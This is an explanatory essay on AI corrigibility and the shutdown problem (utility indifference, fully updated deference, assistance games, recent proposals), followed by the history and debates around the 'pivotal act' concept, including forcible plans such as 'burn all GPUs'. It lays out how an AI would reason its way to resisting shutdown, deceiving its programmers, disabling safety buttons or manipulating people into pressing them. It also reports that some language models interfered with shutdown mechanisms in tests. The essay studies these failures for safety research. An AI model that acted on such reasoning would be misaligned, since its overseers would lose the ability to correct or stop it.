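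The idea is slightly older than the Arbital write-ups. Yudkowsky and Soares date their proposal to 2014 in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Paul Christiano, in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, credits Yudkowsky with introducing the concept to AI and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, with naming it.

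According to the 2015 paper, a corrigible agent does at least the following:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they are broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

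Soares's Arbital page *Corrigibility* adds that the agent does not obscure its thought processes. It also moves repairing a broken shutdown button into a "stronger form" of corrigibility, which developers might not want. An AI that actively helps people shut it down is taking the initiative in an area where developers might prefer it to be passive.

Arbital contributed more by developing points that the paper had covered in a few sentences. The paper mentions that an ideal system would somehow understand that it may be flawed, and Arbital has a page on this idea, called "the hard problem of corrigibility". The paper also briefly rejects uncertainty about the utility function as a solution, and Yudkowsky expanded that objection into "the problem of fully updated deference". Another page describes several attempted solutions and how each fails.

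### Why a maximizer resists

An AI that collects stamps has a reason to resist being switched off or changed to collect bottle caps, even if it has no fear of death, because either would lead to fewer stamps. This is an example of instrumental convergence.

The AI also has a reason to deceive people. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it is more likely to achieve its actual goal if they never discover the mistake.

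A function that suspends an AI when someone presses a button works for a simple program, but an AI that can edit its own code will keep the function only if its goals favour keeping it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an AI whose goal is to collect stamps would remove the function as an obstacle to that goal, and might hide that it had done so.

Penalizing the AI for deception or for blocking the button leaves the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, because the AI still has a reason to look for a form of manipulation that its programmers forgot to penalize. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil. They wanted an AI that never searches for ways around its programmers, even if its programmers are sure the search would fail.

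### The shutdown problem

The paper reduces all this to a small model. An AI takes one action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the AI takes a second action. The task is to write a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The AI shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It does not try to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
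4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The model was meant to isolate one kind of correction and make it simple enough to analyse. Nobody involved expected to attach such a button to a real AI.

The obvious design gives the AI a normal utility function, U_N, if nobody presses the button, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, if somebody does. Suppose the AI expects 10 points from normal operation and 2 from shutting down, and the chance of a press is one half. Its expected score is 6. If it loses 3 points by disabling the button but is then sure of the 10 from normal operation, it scores 7, so it disables the button.

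Making shutdown more attractive creates the opposite problem. If shutting down were worth 15 points, the AI would have an incentive to get the button pressed. If it could not reach the button itself, it might do something alarming so that its programmers would press it.

### Utility indifference

The proposed solution is to make both branches worth the same to the AI. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested this before anyone used the word "corrigibility". He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. An AI that wants to avoid this will go after the detonator or the person. If it values being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it has no reason to interfere with either, and people can still stop it.

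Armstrong made the AI indifferent to the outcome of a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that would decide whether the explosives went off. The probability of an explosion would not affect the AI's decisions before the event, so it would act as though the explosives were certain to fail. He warned that a self-improving AI might find ways to undermine the arrangement.

The 2015 paper applies a version of this to the shutdown button. If a is the AI's first action, the utility function is:

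U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The correction f(a) is the difference between what the AI expects from normal operation and what it expects from shutting down. In the example, it is 10 − 2 = 8. If someone presses the button, the AI gets 2 points for shutting down plus the correction of 8, for a total of 10, which is what it would get without a press. Since it would still lose 3 points by disabling the button and would gain nothing, it leaves the button alone.

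The AI shuts down when somebody presses the button. By then it has already taken its first action, so the correction is fixed, and the AI can raise its score only by increasing U_S.

### What the correction does not fix

A utility-indifferent AI has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose it has to write software for some heavy machinery on a building site. It can include a routine that brings the machines to a safe halt after a press, or it can save a little time by leaving the routine out:

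| | Normal operation | Shutdown utility | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the routine | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Without it | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

Without the routine, pressing the button is a disaster because the machines keep running. But the correction grows enough to cancel the disaster's effect on the AI's score, so the AI leaves the routine out to gain a tenth of a point. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do this however small the gain and however bad the result of pressing the button. This happens because the correction subtracts U_S, so any damage to the AI's ability to shut down makes the correction larger.

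The AI also has a reason to arrange for its button to be pressed when the news is bad. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An AI that just watches the coin expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so normal operation is worth 10 points. The correction makes a press worth 10 points too, so the AI builds the arm because it then expects 10 points however the coin lands.

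This trick is harmless with a coin, but the AI could also use it with a wild gamble, arranging for its button to be pressed unless the gamble paid off. If it could not press the button itself, it could commit to doing something destructive whenever the gamble failed, so that its programmers would press the button.

Armstrong had another version of indifference that avoided the problem with the machinery but still led the AI to take bad gambles. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) later found similar gaps in a simple version, in which the AI receives at shutdown whatever it would then have expected from carrying on. That AI may still plan a route that avoids the button, or turn itself into an agent without one.

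Even a perfect correction would not settle what shutting down means. If an AI were halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once might endanger people, but dismantling the building safely could take days, and part of the AI would have to stay on during that time. It is also unclear how much effort an AI should put into keeping its shutdown button working. An AI that preserved the button at all costs might use up resources checking it repeatedly.

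### The attempts that Arbital recorded

Arbital's page about indifference describes some of the later attempts. In one, the AI gives normal operation a weight of 75% and shutdown a weight of 25%, whatever the real chance that the shutdown button is pressed, so it gains nothing by changing that chance. But suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. If the AI commits to pressing the button only when the asteroid hits, it will act as though the chance of a hit has fallen to 25%. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button only if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

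Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to make the assumed chance of a press match the real one. In a simplified form of their proposal, the AI looks for an action that is best if the chance of a press is assumed to be fixed at q, and that also leads to a press with probability q. Sometimes no such action exists. If q is 10%, the AI should press the button when the asteroid hits, but this makes a press 99% likely. If q is 99%, it does better to press only when the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1% likely. At 1%, pressing when the asteroid hits looks best again, so the AI never settles on an answer.

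The full proposal had the AI reason as if something outside the world set the button's state, so that linking the button to the asteroid would achieve nothing. Arbital's page describes the result as unclear, but raises the possibility that such an AI might give almost no probability to the actual world, where the button does depend on other events.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied an easier problem called interruptibility, for agents that learn from rewards and can't rewrite themselves. Suppose people keep stopping a robot in a certain corridor. A robot that uses Q-learning, a standard method, values the corridor by the best reward it could get afterwards, so it doesn't learn to stay away because of the interruptions. A robot that uses Sarsa, a related method, learns from what actually happened, so it may start avoiding the corridor. A small change to Sarsa prevents this.

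Journalists reported that Armstrong and Orseau had worked out how to build off-switches into AI. According to Arbital's page, their agents are interruptible mostly because they cannot represent an interruption. An AGI that understands its situation, by contrast, would know what the off-switch does.

### The hard problem

A reader of Arbital's page on indifference complained that the approach treated only symptoms. The reader had thought the reason to study corrigibility was to understand intellectual humility, and that good behaviour around off-switches should follow from it. In the reader's view, utility indifference would not provide that understanding even if it worked perfectly.

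Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the problem of building a humble AI. Developers see their AI as unfinished and want to be able to find and fix any mistakes it may contain, and a humble AI would see itself the same way. If its calculations showed that some strange plan had an enormous expected utility, it would take this as a sign that the calculations might be wrong and ask people before acting.

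Ordinary uncertainty does not lead to this behaviour. An AI that is unsure of its utility function can average each plan's utility over the possible functions and carry out the plan with the highest average. If it believes that its programmers' brains contain information about the right answer, it might take the programmers apart to get it. In both cases, the AI does not allow for the chance that its whole way of handling uncertainty is mistaken.

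The page suggests that corrigibility may have a fairly simple core. Human values are detailed, and aliens would presumably have different ones, but aliens building an AI would also want it to accept correction, and so would an AI building another AI. Developers might therefore be able to teach the idea by asking an AI how it would want another AI to behave if it were building one and knew that its own work was prone to errors.

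Testing would be difficult because good behaviour in a weak AI might not last as it became more capable, a problem called context change. The page therefore also recommends specific safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI does not want to remove, with the general principle as a second line of defence.

One reader asked if an AI would be more careful if it thought that most possible utility functions gave a huge negative score to anything outside a small target. The AI might take small steps until it was surer of the target. That could make it cautious, but only about the possibilities it had considered. It might also decide that letting people switch it off was a risk.

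### Fully updated deference

Many people's first idea for a corrigible AI is to make it unsure what people want and have it believe that people know better than it does. It should then accept being switched off, because the decision to switch it off is evidence that it was doing something wrong. Arbital has a page on the main objection to this idea, which its index credits to Yudkowsky. The page's teaser is "Why moral uncertainty doesn't stop an AI from defending its off-switch."

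Suppose that an AI has to develop a piece of land for a town. It thinks there is an even chance that the residents want a park or that they want housing. The right project is worth 10 points and the wrong one is worth nothing. The residents know which they want, but they would do the work less well, so shutting down and leaving it to them is worth 7. The AI could also avoid being switched off, study the residents until it is certain, and then build, at a cost of 1 point for the delay:

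| Policy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Build its best guess now | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Shut down and leave it to the residents | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, study the residents, then build | 10 − 1 = 9 |

If the AI could only choose between building now and shutting down, it would shut down. Once it can also learn what the residents know, it does better to resist shutdown, provided it learns well enough. If studying the residents would leave it only 75% sure, the plan would be worth 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, and the AI would still shut down. The AI would therefore stop deferring as it became more capable. It would resist even before it had finished learning, because it can foresee that it will learn.

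Designers could try to stop the AI from learning by making it believe that the residents' behaviour reveals nothing about which project is right. But then the AI would also learn nothing from a resident reaching for the off-switch, so it would lose its reason to defer. The AI might also find a compromise. If half a park and half a housing estate would score 8 under either hypothesis, the AI would prefer to build that, even if it could never learn any more.

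So far, the residents would be better off if the AI resisted, since they would get 9 points instead of 7. The danger is that they may want something not on the AI's list. Suppose they want a reservoir because the town is running out of water. When they try to stop the AI from building a park, it concludes that they want housing. The 2015 paper makes the same point with an AI that tries to learn which drugs satisfy people most but resists attempts to stop it from drugging them.

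### The reply from assistance games

The objection was aimed largely at Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Its researchers study assistance games, in which an AI tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing what that utility is. "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that such an AI can have a reason to let the person switch it off.

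Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person, who knows which. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the AI waits for permission, the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The AI therefore has an incentive to leave the person in control of the off-switch.

Defenders of assistance games accept that this reason weakens as the AI learns. They argue that it should, because people don't need to switch off an AI that has correctly worked out what they want, and until then the AI has a reason to listen to them. In the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one participant agreed that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but did not find fully updated deference "very compelling" as an objection and had other reasons to doubt the approach.

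MIRI and CHAI disagree mainly about how likely the AI's set of hypotheses is to include the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates MIRI's worry with an AI that believes it is serving human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The colour is the only thing it is uncertain about and willing to learn about. CHAI's approach would work well if the hypotheses were broad enough and the AI correctly understood how people's behaviour relates to what they want. *Human Control* (2023) reports that in some toy problems, assistance games meet every requirement in the 2015 definition. Yudkowsky wanted corrigibility to protect people when the designers had got the hypotheses wrong, which an AI's uncertainty among those hypotheses can't do.

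### A broad target or an unnatural one

Christiano was more optimistic about corrigibility and used the word more broadly. In his essay, a corrigible AI helps him find out whether he built the right AI, keeps him informed about its behaviour, helps him clarify his preferences and leaves him in control of his resources. He expected the act-based agents he had proposed to Yudkowsky on Arbital to be corrigible in this sense. If an AI does what its user would want at each step, and the user wants to be able to correct it, it will accept correction without a special rule about off-switches.

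He also argued that corrigibility is a broad target. An AI that is corrigible enough will help its developers notice and repair its remaining faults, so it should become more corrigible over time. The developers would therefore only need to get close to full corrigibility at first. This would make corrigibility much easier to achieve than a complete and correct account of human values, where a small omission can lead to disaster.

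Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility is unnatural for an AI that is very good at finding plans that lead to particular outcomes, because it has to hold against instrumental convergence in every situation the AI encounters. He also doubts that small errors would correct themselves. For example, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what counts as a legitimate correction may resist the correction that would fix that idea.

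Yudkowsky does not necessarily disagree with Christiano about how simple the concept is, since Arbital's page on the hard problem also allows for a simple core. The question is whether a nearly corrigible AI becomes more corrigible or less. One reply to Yudkowsky is that not all goals are about final outcomes. People can easily build a program whose goal covers how it reaches a result, such as a game-playing agent that must not break a certain rule on the way, and an AI could similarly have a goal of deferring to people. This shows that such goals are possible, but not that they would survive in an AI that can rewrite itself and build successors.

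According to the LessWrong essay *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a draft of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave the intuitions from MIRI's early work on corrigibility as the real reason for MIRI's strong confidence that alignment is hard. Capable people repeatedly failed to solve the problem, which is some evidence that it is hard. But nearly all their attempts concerned agents that maximize an explicit utility function, and the 2015 paper predicted that the eventual solution would probably look nothing like its own framework.

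Developers now train AI systems by other means, and some leading labs have adopted corrigibility as a goal. In tests since 2025, some language models have sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, while others have shut down as instructed.

### Proposals since 2024

Recent proposals mostly change one of the assumptions of the 2015 model. The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. In his essay *The shutdown problem*, he distinguishes indifference from a "preferential gap". Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between being a lawyer and being a musician prefers neither, even if one of them offers an extra dollar.

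In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories in which they run for the same length of time before shutting down. He proves that this, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of time is.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to shut down early, with 3 points, or late, with 10. It can give up 1 point to make sure that it shuts down late. An ordinary maximizer would do so, because a certain 9 points is better than an average of 6.5. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Giving up the point would leave it with 2 points instead of 3 if it shut down early, and 9 instead of 10 if it shut down late, so it keeps the point. The example depends on the agent losing something by resisting. Developers would also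 have to train such preferences into a real system and check that they had succeeded.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the AI into two subagents, one for the normal goal and one for the goal that applies after someone presses the shutdown button. Both must agree on every action, so the shutdown subagent could veto the software that leaves heavy machinery running, which a utility-indifferent AI would be willing to install. The proposal still needs a sensible outcome for when the subagents can't agree.

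*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops the requirement that the AI should not want to be switched off, and makes shutdown its final goal. Such an AI has no reason to pursue unlimited power. If it became able to get past its developers' controls, it would probably do so to shut itself down, which would warn them that it could. The obvious danger, already raised in 2015, is that the AI will threaten or manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. The paper argues that developers can overcome this.

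*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) keeps most of the original requirements and offers a method for making other goals corrigible. The method is supposed to meet all of the paper's requirements except the one about building other agents, which an extension addresses. It would have an advantage over the Off-Switch Game because it can start from any goal and does not need an AI already trying to maximize a person's utility.

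*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the requirements. It replaces the button with shutdown requests of any kind, and requires an AI to comply only in specified circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different situations. It also allows an AI to encourage people to shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. These requirements fit real systems better than ones based on a single button. But somebody has to specify the circumstances, and an AI that misjudges them could refuse a request it should have obeyed.

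## Pivotal act, its definition and its change of meaning

Corrigibility, mild optimization and limits on impact make an AI safer partly by making it do less. But Yudkowsky worried that soon after one group built a safe AGI, another group would build an unsafe one. "Pivotal act" was his term for an action big enough to remove that danger, or at least to improve humanity's chances enormously.

### Two definitions

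Until November 2021, Yudkowsky's Arbital page used "pivotal" for any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later. This included both an AI turning the galaxies into paperclips and an AI making the world safe. An event qualified if it settled a win or a loss, drastically changed the probability of either, or changed the conditions that would later determine which occurred.

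Rob Bensinger of MIRI changed the definition on 16 November 2021, after checking with Yudkowsky. The day before, LessWrong had published a long dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Bensinger had noticed that in conversation, people usually used "pivotal" to mean actions that would save the world. He thought destroying the world was much easier than saving it, so "What is the easiest pivotal act?" had completely different answers depending on whether disasters counted. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good cases, but Bensinger rarely saw anyone use it. He also rarely needed a word that covered both kinds of event.

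Arbital's *Pivotal act* now defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The edit changed the related vocabulary too:

| | Older term | Term since November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Good events | Pivotal achievement | Pivotal act |
| Bad events | Pivotal catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
| Both together | Pivotal event | Astronomically significant event |

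The new definition is clearer in conversation but harder to apply in advance. Under the old one, launching a very powerful AI was pivotal however it turned out. Anyone who calls a launch pivotal under the new one is also claiming that it will turn out well, and people may not know whether it did until long afterwards.

### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Yudkowsky expected people to stretch "pivotal", like other guarded terms, to cover their own projects. They would look for some chain of events through which a project could still matter to the far future, and usually find one.

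Yudkowsky's first example is a system that only reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. It is very safe, but nobody has thought of a theorem whose proof would save the world. The system might advance mathematics, which is useful in alignment research, but Yudkowsky argued that this would probably change the chance of a good outcome very little because mathematics has many other inputs. He added that MIRI would make the system a high priority if somebody thought of a spectacularly clever use for it.

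In the second example, a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity starts offering grants for "AI safety". A researcher may be tempted to propose a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment, because they know how to finish one. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but the funder would be paying for work that academics would have done anyway, and that barely affects the danger used to justify the grant.

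Yudkowsky also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones, and the dealing continues until an ace or some other card stops it. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal either.

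The card comparison is a reply to people who say that companies will build voice assistants rather than general AI because customers want voice assistants. They may be right about the next few products, but building a voice assistant does not stop anyone from building a general AI later, just as drawing other cards leaves the aces in the deck.

A project can be worth funding without being pivotal. Suppose the chance of a red ace is 10%. One project is certain to raise it to 11%, and another that costs the same has one chance in 200 of raising it to 90%. The first adds 1 percentage point and the second adds 0.4 on average, so the first is better to fund. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody would need the category if people could put solid numbers on each project's effect. He thought they were unlikely to manage this, and would drift towards comfortable work without numbers. The term is therefore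 more useful for checking vague arguments than for choosing between projects whose effects people can estimate.

### What counts and what does not

Arbital's page sorts a number of possible events:

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| An unaligned AI takes over the universe | Existential catastrophe |
| A very detailed brain scan reveals how the cortex works, which quickly leads to an unaligned AI | Existential catastrophe |
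| The best enhanced humans become qualitatively smarter than any unenhanced human | Potential pivotal act |
| A task AGI prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence | Potential pivotal act |
| A task AGI uploads people and runs them at speeds closer to an AI's | Potential pivotal act |
| A world government closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline |
| Widely used gene therapy brings everyone up to at least the equivalent of IQ 120 | Borderline |
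| An expensive treatment adds about 5 IQ points, but not reliably for people who are already very clever | Not significant |
| Someone cures cancer, proves the Riemann hypothesis or makes a billion dollars on the stock market | Not significant |

The three entries on intelligence show roughly where Yudkowsky drew the line between pivotal acts and lesser ones. Five more IQ points would make researchers slightly better. Gene therapy for everyone would increase the number of capable people, but the smartest would be no smarter than before. Only the remaining kind of enhancement would produce people who might solve problems that nobody alive can solve.

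An event can be terrible without being an existential catastrophe. In another of the page's examples, robotic cars all malfunction at once and deliberately run over pedestrians. Many people die, but humanity recovers, and the accident may have little effect on which kind of superintelligence comes later.

One LessWrong reader concluded from the definition that destroying every chip factory on Earth with nuclear weapons would be only a borderline case, and that every good pivotal outcome depends on solving alignment. The second conclusion is slightly too strong, because the list includes human intelligence enhancement, which need not involve an AGI. The other entries do all require a task AGI that does what its operators intend.

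### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The page's most detailed example begins with a behaviorist genie, a task AGI that does not model human minds in any detail. It can still design and build molecular nanotechnology. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, which it does without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

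At that speed, a researcher would experience about 27 years in a day, and the group could do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. A rival project a few months behind would no longer put the researchers under much pressure.

The uploading would not save the world by itself, because the researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. Yudkowsky counted it as pivotal because it would change what success depends on. Fifty people who had been rushing in an arms race with the rest of the world would now have practically unlimited time to check their work, so their best strategy would be completely different. He thought this might decide whether the eventual AI achieved nearly all of the value the future could hold or nearly none of it.

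This is also how uploading differs from advancing mathematics. Without the genie there would be no uploads, so its effect does not get lost among other inputs.

The example clarifies the definition but is less convincing as a plan. Running faster would help the researchers with proofs and careful argument, but not with anything that has to happen at normal speed. A 24-hour laboratory experiment would last 27 years for them, and tests on large AI systems would still run at the speed of ordinary computers. The researchers would also have to stay sane and cooperative for centuries of experienced time. The operators would have a machine that reads brains in great detail, which is close to the technology that the page lists as a possible cause of catastrophe.

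Readers have disagreed about what the example implies. In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, one reader insisted that an act is pivotal only if it buys ample time. Another replied that uploading the fifty researchers would count even if it did not guarantee enough time, and the first reader accepted the correction.

### How the act determines the AI

Pivotal acts matter for task AGI because the choice of act determines how capable the system has to be. On Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would let people build an AI that does that one thing, does not do certain others, and is therefore much safer.

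Anyone can build a perfectly safe AI that is useless for a pivotal act. The page's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A sovereign, at the other extreme, could do everything but would need a nearly complete grasp of what people value. The designers of a task AGI would look between these extremes for the least dangerous system that could still perform the act. They could work backwards from the act, listing the abilities it requires and leaving out the rest. For example, an AI that builds brain scanners needs to be excellent at physics and engineering but might not need to know how to persuade people.

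Yudkowsky expected this search to be difficult. Most interesting jobs seem to need general cognitive ability, which makes it hard to leave particular skills out. Many interesting goals also depend on complicated human values. Even "prevent hostile superintelligences" has this problem, since the page adds that the AI should cause only acceptable collateral damage, and somebody has to tell it what is acceptable.

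In the 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that a smaller job would not be enough. He expected that between three months and two years after the first AGI, too many groups would have code that could destroy the world if they turned up its intelligence. He thought the first group to build an AGI would have to use it to prevent that. He said that if people could prevent it without an AGI, they could do so already, and he knew of no way to do it.

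He went further the next year in "AGI Ruin", arguing that there are no "pivotal weak acts". Such an act would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. An AI too weak to be dangerous could do it, but people could not already do it themselves. He reasoned that an AI capable of so large a change would be powerful, and that its limits alone would not make it safe. His example of a sufficient act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI models. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes his argument and agrees with it, although Critch is one of the main critics of pivotal acts.

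If Yudkowsky was right, choosing the easiest pivotal act reduces the alignment problem but cannot remove it, because even the least dangerous AI capable of such an act would be dangerous. His argument assumes that other groups would soon catch up and that governments would do little in the meantime. If either assumption is too pessimistic, a weaker AI might be enough.

### How the term spread

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, writes in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) that Yudkowsky wrote up the term “pivotal act” on Arbital in 2015, but that Arnold himself began hearing people discuss it only in 2020. According to Arnold, it became much more common when MIRI published a series of conversations in late 2021, beginning with the one between Yudkowsky and Ngo.

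This is one person's recollection, but it fits the other evidence. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* list has 13 posts, the earliest being the November 2021 dialogue and the latest from August 2025. The list includes only posts that people thought to label, so it could easily omit earlier discussion.

Arnold thought most people had picked up the meaning from context and never read the page. He saw them using "pivotal act" for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. The explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?* gives a similar popular meaning, a unilateral action that uses powerful AI to greatly reduce the risk from AI, usually by slowing its development. Mayer (2023) found in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* that many people took the term to mean using an AGI to take over the world.

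A delay can qualify under the Arbital definition, but only as part of a larger plan. One reply to Arnold gives the example of a second plan that is sure to succeed if humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. A six-year delay would then be enough, but without the second plan, humanity would face the same danger six years later. The person who replied preferred acts that create as much delay as people turn out to need, because predictions about what researchers will manage in a fixed number of years often fail. When Arnold pointed out the missing half to people in person, it seemed to be news to them.

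Some readers blamed the page itself. One objected to its statement that stretching a guarded term is a discourtesy, arguing that an author cannot make something rude by declaring it so. The same reader disliked finding two synonyms and two abandoned terms in the first few paragraphs, and was about 95% sure that the "AI alignment researchers" whose habits the page mentions were half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The reader gave up on the page and decided to use the term as other people did. Arnold replied that Yudkowsky had written the page for a site that was never really finished, as background for a field he hoped to build.

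Another reader thought the choice of words had caused the trouble. "Pivotal" already means something in ordinary English, so people assume they understand the phrase. The reader suggested that a duller name taken from the definition, such as "gigayear benefit", would have needed less effort to protect its meaning. That seems right, since people who come across "gigayear benefit" will probably look it up.

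### Heroic acts and gradual change

A critic in the comments on Arnold's post wanted people to stop using the term. He argued that it divides actions into pivotal and non-pivotal ones when their effects vary by degrees, and that it encourages people to think up heroic interventions, though complex systems mostly become safe in other ways.

His example was a nuclear power plant. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down properly. But most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading. He expected AI safety to be similar. He also thought commercial incentives would help, because aligned systems often perform better and developers would therefore want them, but he did not claim these incentives would be enough.

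He added that one sharp division tends to lead to others. People who divide actions into pivotal and non-pivotal may next divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that cannot. They then conclude that a tool for inspecting an AI's reasoning helps only with weak systems, without asking how far its usefulness extends. He also challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the last three billion years.

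The main reply, evidently from Bensinger, was that AGI is new, so the rarity of such acts in the past is weak evidence about whether one is needed now. He called objections such as "heroism never makes a big difference in real life" extremely general, and said that people can't tell from such rules when a situation is the exception. He thought AGI would destroy the world by default, and saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate action. He also thought a concrete plan looks harder than a vague one only because its problems are visible.

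The critic replied that he had never denied that heroism can make a difference, but had claimed only that most safety comes from elsewhere. They actually disagreed about whether many small improvements can add up to safety. Defining the term cannot settle that question. The comparison with nuclear power works only if the layers of protection are in place before the first potentially fatal failure.

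Arnold was undecided about much of this. He suggested that people who reject the idea should stop using the term rather than weaken its meaning. He still found the term useful for pointing out that a collection of helpful-sounding plans may not add up to a way out of danger.

### Critch's case against unilateral plans

Critch's objection is about what happens to an organization that intends to perform a pivotal act. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out an argument he had heard from dozens of people:

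1. AGI could cause human extinction if its makers do not align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, though he would say that "the world", not "the group", lets the other projects continue. He rejects the third because the group does not have to stop everyone else by itself. Well before it has an AGI, it will probably have surprising capabilities it can show to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

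He also argues that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The group would have to recruit people willing to sabotage or threaten other companies, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its members would start to distrust each other. Competitors would learn of the plan from former employees and fear for their property and physical safety, which would give them a reason to race. If the group built a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it quickly before anyone could interfere.

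Critch wanted humanity to have a way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, such as devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, but he didn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build it. In his second post he called the alternative a "pivotal process", in which several countries and companies each contribute part of a large change. For example, they might secure the internet and install pulse emitters that switch off equipment running rogue AI agents. He granted that this would involve very difficult coordination problems, but thought it safer than one laboratory changing the world all at once.

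Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on Critch's second post, that this plan sounded less frightening mainly because it was vague. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Other readers worried that a clever AI might hack the monitoring system, or that a false alarm might lead it to attack equipment in another country.

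One commenter on the first post thought the real disagreement was about persuasion. People who favour a unilateral act generally do so because they do not expect institutions such as the United Nations to act in time. If they are right, saying that humanity should handle the problem does not help. Another commenter suggested that the first safe AI could instead help people defend themselves, for instance by producing vaccines against engineered viruses and deterring attacks, but later acknowledged that a cautious project might lose its lead to less careful ones.

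Critch's criticism applies mainly to plans for forcibly stopping other projects. It is much weaker against human intelligence enhancement, which requires no attack on anyone. Uploading is somewhere in between. Fifty uploaded people with centuries of extra thinking time would have an enormous advantage, and competitors could fear that almost as much as sabotage, even if their computers were left undamaged.

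### MIRI and the idea since 2025

In late 2025, participants in a LessWrong discussion under the post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalled how MIRI had used the idea internally. One believed that around 2016 MIRI deliberately switched from aiming for a sovereign to aiming for a corrigible AI with just enough scientific and engineering ability to stabilize the world, so that a team, probably of uploaded people, could then solve the rest of alignment. Another remembered conversations at MIRI about melting all GPUs. This person had suggested using AI to make billions of dollars and was told that the act had to be much bigger. That agrees with the page's list, where making a billion dollars is not significant.

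The post criticizes MIRI's earlier plan, from about 2013, to build a world-altering friendly AI. It argues that a small team could easily have missed hidden safety problems, that success would have given a few people enormous power, and that most of the world would not have agreed to this. One reply conceded that the plan was very bad but said its defenders had only ever claimed that the alternatives were worse.

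MIRI now argues publicly for political action. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A participant in the 2025 discussion described MIRI as still working on a pivotal act, in the form of an international ban on AI, perhaps followed by a programme to increase human intelligence. MIRI's own writers may not use the term this way themselves.

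The same person said that the Arbital page contains no example of taking over the world. That is true of its uploading and human enhancement examples, but less clearly true of preventing all hostile superintelligences, because an AI that could do this would need some way to stop anyone on Earth from building one.

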